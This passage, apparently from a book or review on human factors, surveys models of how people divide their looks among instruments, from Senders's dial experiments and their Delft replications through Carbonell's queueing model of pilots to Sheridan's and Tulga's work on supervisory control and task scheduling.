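Senders's theory has no term for the position of a dial, and he didn't report how he arranged his dials. Eisma and colleagues used a different arrangement in each of their seven videos and ranked the arrangements by how far a perfect observer's eyes would have to travel. In the easiest arrangement, the two fastest dials were in the middle column. In the hardest, they were in opposite corners, with the two slowest in the middle.

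In the easiest arrangement, with the fast dials in the middle, the students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second and the slowest 0.13 times. In the hardest, they looked at the fastest 0.43 times a second and the slowest 0.25 times. Senders's theory predicts 0.58 and 0.06, after allowing for repeated looks at the same dial, which a recording can't show. In the easiest arrangement, then, students looked at the fastest dial nearly as often as predicted. They looked at the slowest about twice as often as predicted, but this gap was much smaller than in the other arrangements. Some of the shallow slope of 1964 may therefore have come from where the dials were.

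Position also affected the order in which people looked at the dials. Of about 105,000 moves between dials, 64 percent went to a dial directly beside, above or below the current one, compared with the 47 percent expected if all moves had been equally likely. Senders's assumption that the next dial doesn't depend on the current one is therefore at best an approximation, and probably a poor one on a large panel.

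The experiment also provided the detection scores that the 1966 report lacks. The students caught about half of the crossings, and their score rose from 48 percent in the first video to 51 percent in the last. They caught only 31 percent on the slowest dial, although they looked at it more than the theory required, perhaps because it is hard to judge exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line. The overall score was 53 percent with the best arrangement and 48 percent with the hardest.

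People missed half the crossings, although by Senders's estimate they should just have had time for these six dials. A press counted only if it came within half a second of a crossing, and crossings were frequent, so the score does not test his estimate for needles that rarely pass a distant mark. With so many crossings, some randomly timed presses would also have counted as hits, so the scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how much people noticed.

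Participants whose looks more closely matched what the dials were doing tended to detect more crossings. Eisma and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 between the two in their 2020 review of Senders's models.

### Hiding the other dials

Fast dials have high bandwidth, but they are also more *salient*, meaning that they attract the eye more. The 2018 experiment could not separate the effects of bandwidth and salience. Students might look often at a fast dial because they have learned that it needs frequent checks, or because its movement catches their eye each time.

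Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, separated the two by hiding every dial except the one the person was looking at. They showed 33 students the same seven videos, shortened to a minute each, once in full and once through a circular window that followed their gaze with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. The window was 8.3 degrees wide and each dial was 5.3 degrees wide, so students could see one whole dial on an otherwise grey screen. Nineteen students began with the full view and fourteen with the window.

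The average slope of looks against bandwidth fell from 0.47 with the full view to 0.095 with the window. This drop was about 1.6 times its standard deviation across participants, a very large effect. The steepest slope for any participant with the window was 0.34, still below the full-view average.

| Arrangement (1 = least eye travel) | Slope in 2018, full view | Slope in 2023, full view | Slope in 2023, window |
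|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

The window also made the students look around less and hold each look longer, but that alone can't explain the flat slopes. Judging by the fitted lines, the six dials together got about 2.0 looks a second with the full view and 1.4 with the window, a fall of 30 percent, while the slope fell by 80 percent. They still moved their eyes between dials, but with little preference for the fast ones.

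The effect of pointer speed on looking almost disappeared with the window, as expected if people had been seeing the movement from the corner of the eye. The effect of the pointer being near the line weakened but remained. Eisma and colleagues suggested that people stayed on a dial when they saw its pointer close to the line and left when it was far away. The remaining effect is the best evidence in either experiment for conditional sampling in the original sense, because with the window people could use only what they had seen while looking at the dial itself. However, it supports only the idea that people decide whether to leave a dial, not the more elaborate idea that they calculate when to come back.

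With the window, hits fell from 47 percent of crossings to 31 percent. The students also pressed the space bar less often, 0.37 times a second instead of 0.59. About 16 percent of their presses were false alarms, compared with 20 percent without the window, so they seem to have become less active but no less accurate when they did press.

Peripheral vision may not always account for four-fifths of the relation between bandwidth and looking. The arrangement changed with every video, so whatever the students learned about a position was useless a minute later. They did learn within each video, as the slope of time spent against bandwidth rose between the first and last 15 seconds from 28 to 36 percentage points per hertz with the full view, and from 10 to 16 with the window. Eisma and colleagues thought it plausible that people would rely less on peripheral vision with much more practice, and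 recommended repeating the experiment over days or weeks with one fixed arrangement.

### Simulating Senders's models

Ahmed Bakay had run the window experiment for his master's thesis, *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling* (Bakay, 2022), in which he also simulated Senders's three models on the same videos. He produced 96 sequences of looks from each model, varying settings such as look duration. He also tried simpler rules, including one that always picks the pointer closest in time to its line, given its current position and speed.

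| | Slope of looks per second | Slope of time spent (percentage points per Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, full view | 0.51 | 34 |
| Periodic model | 1.38 | 84 |
| Random constrained model | 1.45 | 101 |
| Conditional model | 3.95 | 83 |
| Pointer closest in time to its line | 0.99 | 48 |

The participants' slope is 0.51 here rather than the published 0.47 because Bakay processed the recordings slightly differently. He concluded that the periodic and random constrained models came closest to the participants' behavior overall, while the conditional model predicted far too many looks, about two per second at the fastest dial alone.

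This is weaker evidence against conditional sampling than it seems. In Bakay's version, the observer looks again when the pointer's *expected* position reaches the line, not when the chance of a crossing reaches some level. But the line was at the pointer's mean, and the expected position r(t)Y returns to the mean when r(t) is zero, whatever the last reading Y was. In principle, then, the wait depends only on bandwidth and not on the last reading. The simulated time spent on each dial fits this, because the conditional model gave a slope of 83 percentage points per hertz, the same as the slope for these six dials if time is exactly proportional to bandwidth.

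Bakay's periodic model chose each dial at random, with probability proportional to bandwidth, so it was not really periodic. The random constrained model did the same but gave priority to overdue dials. All three simulations therefore mostly test whether people divide their time in proportion to bandwidth, but people divide it much more evenly than that.

The rule that picks the pointer closest in time to its line did better than any of Senders's models on both measures in the table. It did worse on look duration, which hardly changed with bandwidth in the simulation but increased with bandwidth for the participants. A person could follow this rule only by knowing what all six pointers were doing at once, which requires peripheral vision.

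### What survives of Senders's account

When dials have similar limits and swings, people look more often at the faster ones, and how often they look rises roughly linearly with the dial's speed. This is the most secure finding, and it has now held for more than a hundred people. But the slope varies with how the dials are arranged and with what people can see around the dial they are looking at, so a designer can't apply the slope from one panel to another.

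Little evidence now supports the idea that people sample in order to reconstruct the signals. Their glances depend on where the pointers are, and Eisma and colleagues noted that, in a related study, people could hardly remember the pointer angles after a video. The sampling theorem may still help estimate how demanding a panel is, but it doesn't describe what the person is doing.

The role of learned expectation is harder to judge. The student whose fastest meter failed in 1964 kept looking back at the motionless needle for several minutes. If she had relied only on movement in her peripheral vision, she should have stopped looking at it almost at once. She had practiced for ten hours, while the Delft students had a minute with each arrangement. A pilot with years in the same cockpit is presumably more like her, so the Delft experiments probably understate the role of expectation in skilled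 work.

Senders's attentional load also counts only what a person learns from the dial they are looking at. This probably overstates the number of looks needed for large moving pointers on one screen, since the person also picks up something about the other dials from the corner of the eye. That is harder on the many displays that show changes as numbers or text, and an operator who has to open a separate page for each vehicle can't see the others at all. Much like a student looking through the window, that operator has to rely on memory and expectation to decide where to look next.

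## Carbonell's queue of instruments and its flight simulator test

Senders's theory has no term for the harm done when a person fails to read a dial. A fuel gauge hardly moves, so by the sampling theorem it needs very few looks, but a pilot who misses an unexpected drop in fuel may lose the aircraft. A roll indicator moves quickly, yet in some conditions a small unnoticed roll does little harm. During a landing, the altimeter moves quickly and a misjudged height can be fatal.

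Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, proposed that before every look, a pilot considers how likely each instrument is to have passed a limit since he last read it, and how bad that would be. In his model, the pilot then looks at the instrument that would be most dangerous to leave unread.

### Instruments waiting in a queue

In queueing theory, a queue consists of customers waiting for a server and a rule for choosing who goes next. In Carbonell's model, the pilot is the server, the instruments are the customers, and each look is a service. An instrument rejoins the queue as soon as the pilot has read it, so with six instruments, five are always waiting.

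Carbonell needed a queue that serves the most urgent instrument first, as an emergency department does with patients, but in which priorities change during the wait. Mathematicians had recently studied two such queues. Jackson gave each customer a random starting number and let everyone's priority rise at the same rate. Kleinrock let priorities rise at different rates, so one customer could overtake another while both were waiting. Carbonell's queue combines the two, because an instrument's priority depends on its last reading and then rises at its own rate. The equations were too hard to solve directly, so Carbonell simulated the queue on a computer.

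Senders and colleagues set out the model in full in their 1969 report, which Carbonell co-wrote. Let Pᵢ be the probability that instrument i is now past its limit, and Cᵢ the cost of its being there. The cost stays the same throughout one phase of flight, such as level flight or landing, and changes when the pilot begins another. The total cost of looking at nothing is then

C = Σ CᵢPᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ), summed over all the instruments.

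Looking at an instrument removes its term from the sum, because the pilot now knows what it shows. The remaining sum is the cost of not looking at the others. The pilot minimizes this cost by picking the instrument with the largest term, so each instrument's term is its priority.

The priority is roughly cost times probability while the probability is small, because dividing by 1 − Pᵢ then makes almost no difference. As the probability approaches one, the division makes the priority grow without limit, so the pilot eventually looks at every instrument with a nonzero cost. Without the division, an instrument with a cost of 1 could never have a priority above 1, and the pilot might ignore it forever.

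The probability comes from the last reading and the time since then, as in the conditional sampling rule of 1966. But that rule assumed that a pointer drifts back to its mean if left alone, whereas a fast jet that has strayed from its altitude stays off it until the pilot does something. If the pilot last read a deviation of Y, then t seconds later

expected deviation = Y × exp(−Kt)

variance = σ² × (1 − r(t)² + Ht).

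K is the speed of the pilot's correction, and is zero if he makes none. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the random fluctuations and r(t) is their autocorrelation. The new term, Ht, covers both the pilot's forgetting and the chance of a steady drift. It makes the uncertainty keep growing while the pilot looks elsewhere.

### Choosing the next look

Suppose a pilot has three instruments, with made-up costs of 10 for attitude, 30 for altitude and 100 for fuel. For simplicity, the probability that an instrument is past its limit is zero when he reads it. This probability then rises every 0.4 seconds, the time one look takes, by 0.10 for attitude, 0.04 for altitude and 0.002 for fuel. At the start, he last read the attitude 0.8 seconds ago, the altitude 0.4 seconds ago and the fuel 4.8 seconds ago.

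| Look | Priority of attitude | Priority of altitude | Priority of fuel | Pilot looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.46 | Attitude |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.61 | 2.67 | Fuel |
| 3 | 2.50 | 4.09 | 0.20 | Altitude |
| 4 | 4.29 | 1.25 | 0.40 | Attitude |

The priorities add up to 6.21 before the first look. Reading the attitude would lower the total to 3.71, slightly less than the 3.75 that would remain after reading the fuel gauge, so the pilot reads the attitude first. He reads the fuel gauge second because, although it has only a 2.6 percent chance of being past its limit, the model assigns a high cost to exceeding that limit. He reads the altitude third, since its priority has grown while he was looking at the other two.

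An instrument's priority also depends on what the pilot sees. If he finds the altitude close to its limit at the third look, its probability of exceeding that limit 0.4 seconds later might be 0.15 instead of 0.04. Its priority would then be 5.29, higher than the attitude's, and he would look at the altimeter again.

In early simulations, Carbonell could make the simulated pilot's job easy, hard or impossible. When every priority was below a set minimum, the simulated pilot looked at nothing. Looks came at nearly regular intervals with a large H, and the looks became irregular when the latest readings counted for more. The only penalty for a look in this model is the delay it causes to other looks.

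### Three pilots in a Link trainer

To test the model, Carbonell and his colleagues recorded where pilots looked in a Link C-11B trainer, a cockpit simulator modified to handle more like a modern fighter. Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968) reported in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation* that the model's simulated looks correlated well with the pilots' real ones. The 1969 report gives the details.

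The three pilots, Dante Memmolo, Philip McNamara and James Fisher, were Massachusetts Air National Guard members in their early forties with 5,200 to 7,000 hours of flying experience. After five hours of practice in the trainer, each flew three simulated approaches to Boston's Logan Airport, which they already knew. An approach took about nine minutes and had three phases: level flight and the start of the descent, a full turn, and the final approach to the runway. The equipment failed to record the cross-pointer properly, so two of the pilots flew three more approaches to provide data for the final phase.

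A computer stored the instrument readings and the pilot's control movements ten times a second. Unlike the Air Force studies, this experiment therefore had a record of both the pilot's eye movements and the instruments.

The experimenters tracked the pilots' eyes with electrodes on the skin, which pick up a change in voltage when the eyeball turns. The pilots said the electrodes bothered them less than an oxygen mask and helmet. Sideways movements showed clearly, but blinking and talking disturbed the vertical signal, and the people reading the traces could not always tell which of the panel's three rows a pilot was looking at. Sometimes they had to infer it. Two upward movements in succession, for example, meant that the eyes must have started at the bottom. They left out stretches they couldn't read. They may therefore have assigned some looks to the wrong instrument, and the report gives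 no error rate.

After the flights, the pilots filled in a questionnaire. For each instrument and phase, they rated the instrument's importance and gave the smallest deviation they could detect, the deviation they would correct, and the deviation that would make them panic. They also drew curves showing how their concern would grow from calm to panic if the instrument stopped working.

The researchers used these answers to set each instrument's cost, limit and H, and took its bandwidth and variance from the recorded signals. Every 0.4 seconds the simulated pilot chose an instrument and read its value from the recording of the real flight. Each simulation ran for 240 looks, or 96 seconds of flight. The seven simulations covered the turn for all three pilots and each of the other two phases for two pilots.

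### How the two models compared

The table shows the percentage of looks each instrument received during the turn, for two of the pilots.

| Instrument | Fisher, observed | Fisher, simulated | Memmolo, observed | Memmolo, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 22.7 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Airspeed | 12.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Altimeter | 14.4 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Pitch and roll | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
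| Rate of climb | 14.4 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

In the seven simulations, the average error per instrument ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The model did best on pitch and roll, which the pilots looked at most, and worst on the rate of climb.

Senders and colleagues also tested the sampling-theorem model on the same pilots. They measured the bandwidth of each instrument's deviations from the pilot's target value, and predicted that each instrument's share of the pilot's time would equal its share of the total bandwidth. The next table gives the correlations between predicted and observed shares in the first two phases.

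| Pilot and phase | Sampling-theorem model | Queueing model |
|---|---|---|
| Memmolo, level flight and descent | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Memmolo, turn | 0.730 | 0.974 |
| McNamara, level flight and descent | 0.190 | 0.994 |
| McNamara, turn | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Fisher, turn | 0.903 | 0.984 |

The queueing model did better every time, but in three of the five cases the simpler model also reached 0.9. The simpler model failed badly for McNamara in level flight, where it predicted that he would spend a third of his time on the altimeter and he spent less than a tenth.

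These figures favor the sampling-theorem model because they leave out engine speed and rate of turn, two of the instruments it predicted worst. With both included, its correlations in the turn fall to about 0.75 for McNamara and 0.66 for Fisher. But the queueing simulations didn't cover those two instruments, so nobody knows whether the queueing model would have predicted them better.

On the final approach, the sampling-theorem model's correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7 for McNamara and between −0.15 and −0.49 for Fisher. The model predicted that Fisher would spend 1 percent of his time on the cross-pointer and 26 percent on engine speed, but on his first run he spent 23 percent and 3 percent.

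The pilot's control over the instruments explains this failure. The students in Senders's dial experiments couldn't affect the needles. If a pilot watches the cross-pointer closely and corrects every small deviation, it hardly moves, so the model predicts that he needs to look at it only rarely. The cross-pointer's signal had a bandwidth of 0.018 Hz when Fisher was flying and 0.12 Hz when McNamara was. Senders and his colleagues inferred that Fisher was controlling the aircraft more tightly. They concluded that a pilot's looks depend on what the instruments could do if he stopped controlling them, which is what the queueing model tries to represent.

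### How much the good fit proves

According to Senders and colleagues, the queueing model accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance over all pilots and phases. Their published errors allow a stricter comparison, with a naive guess that every instrument gets the same number of looks. The fit is still good overall, with a squared error about 91 percent lower than that of the guess. The reduction is about 95 percent in the turn. The fit is weakest on the final approach, where a missed reading is most dangerous. The reduction there is only 77 percent, and for Fisher's final approach it is only 58 percent.

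A more serious problem is that the researchers adjusted the model's constants after comparing early runs with the eye movements it was supposed to predict. Those runs predicted too many looks at some instruments and too few at others. The researchers found that the errors were related to the shape of the signals' spectra, and added a rule of thumb to correct the bandwidths. They also tried different limits between the deviations that the pilots had named, and experimented considerably with multiplying all the H values by different factors.

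The researchers also had to choose which costs to use. Each pilot had given one set as numbers and another as graphs. The researchers generally used the numbers, but the graphs worked better in a couple of cases. McNamara had erased his costs for the final approach and written in new ones, which distorted the results. The old ones were still legible and worked better. Memmolo had first marked the rate of climb as not applicable in one phase and then given it a cost. He hardly ever looked at it, and a cost of zero fitted best, which is presumably why the simulation predicted 0.0 percent for that instrument in the turn.

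Senders and colleagues took these two episodes as a sign that too much thinking can make people's answers about a practised skill less accurate. They may be right, but if researchers use the eye movements to choose which of a pilot's answers to keep, those answers are no longer an independent prediction of the eye movements.

The model also had many constants for so few results. Each channel had five, and the simulations of level flight and the turn had six channels because the model treated pitch and roll separately. That makes 30 constants to predict five percentages that have to add up to 100. Twelve of the 30 came from the signals and most of the others started from the pilots' answers, so the problem is less serious than the count suggests. Still, a model with this much freedom should fit better than one with only the bandwidths to adjust.

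The researchers could have set the constants using one of a pilot's flights and then predicted his looks on the others. They could also have run the model with equal costs to measure how much the costs contributed. They reported neither test. The study is therefore decent evidence that a rule based on risk can reproduce how pilots divide their looks, but much weaker evidence that it would predict the looks of a fourth pilot or of the same three pilots on another panel.

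### Shares of looks and missed deviations

We could predict perfectly how often a pilot looks at each instrument and still not know what he misses. Suppose two pilots both give the altimeter a tenth of their looks, and each look lasts 0.4 seconds. One looks at it every four seconds, while the other looks at it for two seconds in a row and then ignores it for 18 seconds. If the altitude goes past its limit for four seconds, the first pilot always has a chance to see it, but the second misses it 70 percent of the time.

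To predict misses, a model also has to get the timing of the looks right. Senders and colleagues knew this and suggested using a valid model to calculate the probability that a pilot would see a brief signal of a given length. Their simulation already printed a message whenever a value passed its limit, but they didn't publish a count of these messages or compare them with what the pilots noticed.

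They could also have used their data to test conditional sampling more directly, by checking whether pilots returned sooner to an instrument that was further from its intended value. But the analysis required computer processing the project had not planned for, so they left it for later, along with a comparison of short sequences of real and simulated looks.

### What the researchers claimed for the model

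Senders and colleagues considered the model's basic assumptions sound and said they had met their goal of showing that the approach was valid, but they thought it was too early to use the model for design. They believed it had to be tuned for each pilot and phase because so little was known about what the constants meant psychologically. They wanted better questionnaires and separate experiments to measure constants such as H directly.

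They also listed several simplifications in the model. Every look had the same length, although a longer look could count as several in a row. Limits were the same distance above and below the intended value, which is odd for an altimeter near the ground. The model left out panel layout and peripheral vision. It also treated instruments as unrelated, whereas a pilot can learn something about his altitude from the rate of climb. Its predictions were least accurate for rate of climb, airspeed and altimeter, which were among the instruments most closely related to others.

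The queueing model can't estimate workload from an aircraft's specifications because it also needs cost values from people who know the job and, in this test, recordings of actual flights. For a new system that nobody has experience with, Senders and colleagues recommended using the sampling-theorem model instead, even though its predictions were weaker. The designer of such a system would have nothing to check those predictions against.

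Others applied queues to larger units than instruments. Walden's *A queueing model of pilot decision making* treats several flight-management tasks as a queue, handled by a pilot who shares the decisions with a computer.

Senders and colleagues also considered what would happen if an automatic system took over the flying. The person might keep watching the instruments as closely as when flying by hand, so that automation reduced only the manual work, or might watch them as the students had watched the dials. The researchers expected people to behave like the students, but did not test this, since all three of their pilots flew by hand.

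## Sheridan's supervisor: when to look and which task to serve

An autopilot can hold a heading for hours, and a person who checks it during that time will usually find that nothing has changed. Senders and Carbonell had assumed that people keep looking, and modeled how they divide their looks. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned a penalty to each look and worked out how long a supervisor should wait before looking again.

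In *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, Sheridan and Tulga later compared the pilot of an automated aircraft to a corporate manager, whose staff carry out orders and bring information on request. The pilot couldn't do even a fraction of the automated jobs by hand, but has to notice when one goes wrong and fix it. They added that a manager whose company is about to go bankrupt has at least a few minutes to think, while a pilot may not.

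A supervisor of this kind looks at a display to decide whether to change a setting. Looking has value only if the new setting is better than the old one would have been.

### When a look is worth its price

In Sheridan's rule, the supervisor reads the state of a process, sets the controls as well as that reading allows, and leaves the process alone until the next look. The settings fit best right after the look, then fit less well as the process changes and the reading goes out of date.

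Let V(x, u) be the payoff per second when the process is in state x and the controls are at u. If the last reading was x₀, the supervisor knows only the probability p(x | x₀, t) of each state t seconds later. The best the supervisor can expect at that moment is the payoff of whichever setting does best on average over those states. The supervisor has to choose the interval before knowing what the next look will show, so we also average over the readings that might turn up:

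R(t) = Σ p(x₀) × max over u of [Σ V(x, u) p(x | x₀, t)],

where the first sum runs over the possible readings and the second over the possible states. R(t) is highest at t = 0 and falls as the reading ages.

If every look costs c and the supervisor looks every T seconds, the average payoff per second is

(1/T) × [∫ R(t) dt − c], with the integral running from 0 to T.

A short interval between looks keeps R high but raises the penalty per second for looking. A longer interval lowers that penalty but leaves the controls badly set for much of the time. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average is highest when R(T) equals the average itself. The supervisor should therefore look again as soon as the reward at that moment has dropped to the average for the whole cycle, including the penalty for the look.

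A look could use up money, fuel or space on a crowded radio link, but for someone with several things to watch, it mostly uses time. In Carbonell's queue, the only penalty for a look is the delay to other instruments, so a pilot with just one instrument would have no reason to look away from it. If every look carries its own penalty, even a supervisor with a single process should wait a while between looks.

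### A worked example

Suppose that a supervisor sets a pump to match the flow of water into a tank, and that the flow drifts at random. Right after a look the setting is exactly right. The variance of the error then grows by g every second, and the supervisor loses points at a rate equal to the squared error. The expected loss t seconds after a look is gt, which averages gT/2 over an interval of T seconds. Adding the price of the look gives

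average loss per second = gT/2 + c/T,

which is smallest when

T = √(2c/g).

| Price of a look, c (points) | Error variance added per second, g | Best interval (seconds) | Average loss per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The best interval between looks doubles if the loss from each look quadruples, and halves if the error grows four times as fast. At the best interval, errors and looks each account for half the total loss.

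When a signal changes four times as fast, Senders's ideal observer has to look four times as often to meet a fixed standard of accuracy. Sheridan's supervisor looks only twice as often and accepts a larger error, because keeping the error down would now take more frequent looks.

In this example, a supervisor who waits twice or half as long as the best interval loses only 25 percent more than necessary. An experiment therefore needs a lot of data or strong incentives to show whether people choose the best interval or just a reasonable one.

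Most real processes don't drift without limit. If the flow tends to return to its usual level, an old reading eventually becomes useless and the error stops growing. Suppose the flow has a variance of 1, its correlation with its present value falls to 0.37 after ten seconds, and the pump follows the expected return to normal. One look then gains a total of 5 points over all the time that follows. If each look subtracts 1 point from the score, it is best to look about every 4 seconds, and if it subtracts 4 points, about every 15. If it subtracts more than 5, the supervisor does best to set the pump for the usual flow and never look.

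### Several processes at once

When a supervisor watches several processes, each look at one loses what they could have gained by looking at the others. If every look takes the same time and errors grow steadily, as in the pump example, the supervisor minimizes total error by looking at each process with a frequency proportional to the square root of its g. If the processes are all alike, the implied loss per look rises with the square of their number, because each look delays looks at more of the others, which have already gone longer without one.

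For the six dials of 1964, the square root gives a different prediction from Senders's. The table compares both predictions with the students' looks, as percentages of all looks. Each dial's g is assumed to be proportional to its bandwidth.

| Bandwidth (Hz) | In proportion to bandwidth | In proportion to its square root | Recorded looks | Looks corrected for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 40 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
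| 0.32 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The square root comes much closer, whichever version of the students' looks we use. But this match is limited evidence, because the students had to catch extreme readings, not keep an average error small, and the needles moved smoothly instead of in random steps. For smooth movement, the error variance at first grows with the square of time, so the same reasoning makes looks proportional to bandwidth to the power of two-thirds. That gives the fastest dial 32 percent of looks and the slowest 5 percent. The positions of the dials also affect where people look. Still, the extra looks at slow dials are not necessarily a failing, because someone who wants to keep the average error low, and has too little time to keep up with everything, should look at slow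 dials more than the sampling theorem requires.

### Paying for each sample

In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse put people in a situation close to the one the rule describes. Each person had to predict a signal made by passing random noise through a second-order filter, which smooths the noise so that the signal wanders irregularly but with some momentum. Participants decided when to sample the signal and where to set the control. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the mean squared difference between the signal and the control setting, averaged over time, and lower scores were better.

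Because the experimenters knew the filter and the charges, they could calculate the optimal strategy and compare people's choices with it. People departed from it in several consistent ways. For example, they tended not to choose long intervals, even when those were best.

Senders's students also looked too often at slow dials, but they lost nothing by looking and may just have had time to spare. Spare time doesn't explain looking too often when each look takes away points and the person can simply wait.

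People may dislike being out of touch with a process they are responsible for, or they may overestimate how fast it drifts. A more charitable explanation is that they can't match the optimal strategy's predictions. That strategy makes the best possible prediction from the last sample, and few people can do that in their heads for a second-order filter. If a person's error grows twice as fast as the ideal predictor's, the formula for steady growth gives a best interval for that person about 30 percent shorter. Separating these explanations would require measuring how quickly each person's predictions go wrong and calculating the best interval from that.

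Whatever the reason, a designer shouldn't assume that operators will leave a reliable system alone for as long as would be best. Unnecessary checks do little harm when the operator has nothing else to do, but on a crowded panel they take time away from other channels.

### Choosing which uncertainty to reduce

Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, had already treated looking and controlling as one problem. They modeled the operator as an ideal estimator (a Kalman filter) joined to an ideal controller. The estimator keeps a running best guess of the vehicle's state and tracks how uncertain that guess is. Each reading improves the guess, and less noisy readings improve it more. Operators read the display they are looking at with little noise and the others, seen out of the corner of the eye, with more, so by choosing where to look they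 choose which uncertainty to reduce.

For a single quantity, let s be the variance of the operator's error, g the variance that disturbances add per second, and n the noise in the reading. The uncertainty changes at the rate

ds/dt = 2as + g − s²/n.

The number a is positive if the vehicle's deviations grow when it is left alone and negative if they die out. When the operator looks straight at the display, n is small and the last term reduces the uncertainty. If a is zero and the operator can't see the display at all, only g is left, and the uncertainty grows steadily, as in the pump example.

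Baron and Kleinman weighted each uncertainty by how much the controller relies on that quantity, then searched for the repeating pattern of looks that minimized the weighted sum. A quantity that matters little for steering therefore gets few looks, even if the operator knows it poorly. They also allowed the sum to include a direct penalty for sampling.

In one worked example, an operator had to control two axes, each shown on its own display, and lost a tenth of a second with every move between displays. When the axes were identical, the best pattern was to divide the time equally and look at each display once every 1.1 seconds or so. When one axis was harder to control, its display got more of the time. Once the difference in difficulty was large enough, the best plan was to control the easier axis entirely by peripheral vision.

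They had no eye-movement data from an equivalent task to compare with these results. In an experiment by Levison and Elkind, people with two similar axes did divide their time about equally, but took 2.5 to 3 seconds to cycle through both. The signals in that experiment were slower, so the difference in timing is only weak evidence for or against the results.

The equation for the uncertainty doesn't contain the readings, so the operator in this model could plan every look in advance, and an alarming value would not make the operator look again sooner. This follows from penalizing the squared error, because the operator's error after a look grows at the same rate whatever the reading was. When the harm comes from crossing a limit, as in the conditional sampling rule of 1966, the last reading matters a great deal.

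### Blocks moving towards a deadline

A supervisor who sees that something needs doing must then do it, which can take much longer than looking. For his doctoral thesis, Kamil Tulga worked with Sheridan to study what people do when several such tasks need doing at once. In *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, Tulga and Sheridan (1980) described the problem as dividing one resource, over time, among tasks that appear at random, last for different periods and bring different rewards.

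They turned the tasks into blocks on a computer screen. Each block moved at a constant speed towards a deadline and disappeared when it got there. The person could work on only one block at a time, by holding a cursor level with it, which made the block narrower at a fixed rate. A block's height showed how much each unit of its width was worth, so the aim was to remove as much area as possible before the blocks reached the deadline.

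Sheridan and Tulga reported the first results, from three people. In the basic version, blocks arrived in three queues, on average one every 20 seconds in each. A block took 5 seconds of work and stayed on the screen for 50 seconds unless someone removed it. On average, the work should have filled 3 × 5/20, or three-quarters, of the person's time. The blocks in that run were worth about a third more than these averages imply, so the person was probably busier. Each run lasted 400 seconds, and the experimenters changed one thing at a time.

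| Condition | Average load implied by the settings | Value available | Share earned, mean of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.75 | 98.7 | 93% |
| Blocks move 2.5 times as fast | 0.75 | 98.7 | 89% |
| Blocks move at different speeds | 0.75 | 98.7 | 92% |
| Blocks arrive every 15 seconds per queue | 1.0 | 122.2 | 80% |
| Block values vary more | 0.75 | 197.6 | 93% |
| Unfinished blocks earn part of their value | 0.75 | 98.7 | 94% |
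| Work goes half as fast | 1.5 | 98.7 | 65% |

The three people's scores were never more than about six percentage points apart. Shorter deadlines mattered surprisingly little. When the blocks moved 2.5 times as fast, people had 20 seconds instead of 50 but lost only an additional four percent of the value. They lost much more when there was a lot more work or the work went more slowly.

In the row with more frequent blocks, people earned more in total than in the basic version, about 98 units against 92, but the value they lost more than tripled, from 7 units to 24. Which condition looks better therefore depends on whether you count the work done or the tasks missed.

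### The optimal schedule

To find out how close people came to the best possible performance, Tulga wrote an algorithm that plans an order for all the blocks on the screen. It starts with single blocks, then builds pairs, threes and so on, discarding any order in which a block would reach its deadline before earning anything. If two orders contain the same blocks and end in the same queue, and one earns at least as much by an earlier time, the algorithm drops the other. Discarding these orders saves a lot of calculation, because six blocks can be arranged in 720 complete orders. The algorithm then starts on the first block of the best plan and plans again whenever a new block appears.

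The rule becomes simple when all deadlines are far away and switching to any block takes equally long. The person should then pick the block with the highest value times speed of work, which is the one that yields the most value per second.

Planning helps when deadlines are nearer. Suppose every block takes 5 seconds. Block A is worth 2 and is due in 6 seconds, while block B is worth 5 and is due in 12. A person who starts with B because it is worth more won't have time to finish A, but a person who starts with A can finish both and earn 7.

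But suppose that after 3 seconds another block worth 5 appears, which has to be finished within 8 seconds. The person who started with B finishes it at 5 seconds and the new block at 10, for a total value of 10. The planner, still busy with A, can no longer finish both valuable blocks and ends up with 7. The plan was the best one for the blocks already on the screen, but it left no slack for new ones.

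Sheridan and Tulga gave the algorithm three adjustable numbers to make it more like a person. The first was a delay, matched to each person's average reaction time. The second made rewards count for less the later they came in the plan. At its highest setting, the algorithm considered only the next block. The third made blocks count for less the further they were from the deadline, much as Carbonell's priorities rise while an instrument waits. A high value produced a strategy of "putting out bonfires", which means always attending to whatever is about to be lost.

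When all the blocks were on the screen from the start, full planning necessarily worked best. When new blocks kept arriving, the algorithm sometimes earned slightly more if it discounted the later steps a little, for the reason the example shows. An algorithm that knew which blocks were likely to come would not need this discounting, and an earlier version did include such a forecast. Tulga and Sheridan (1977) found in *Modeling human decision making behavior in supervisory control* that, in preliminary trials with that version, people performed much like the algorithm but skipped certain moves that required a quick change of strategy.

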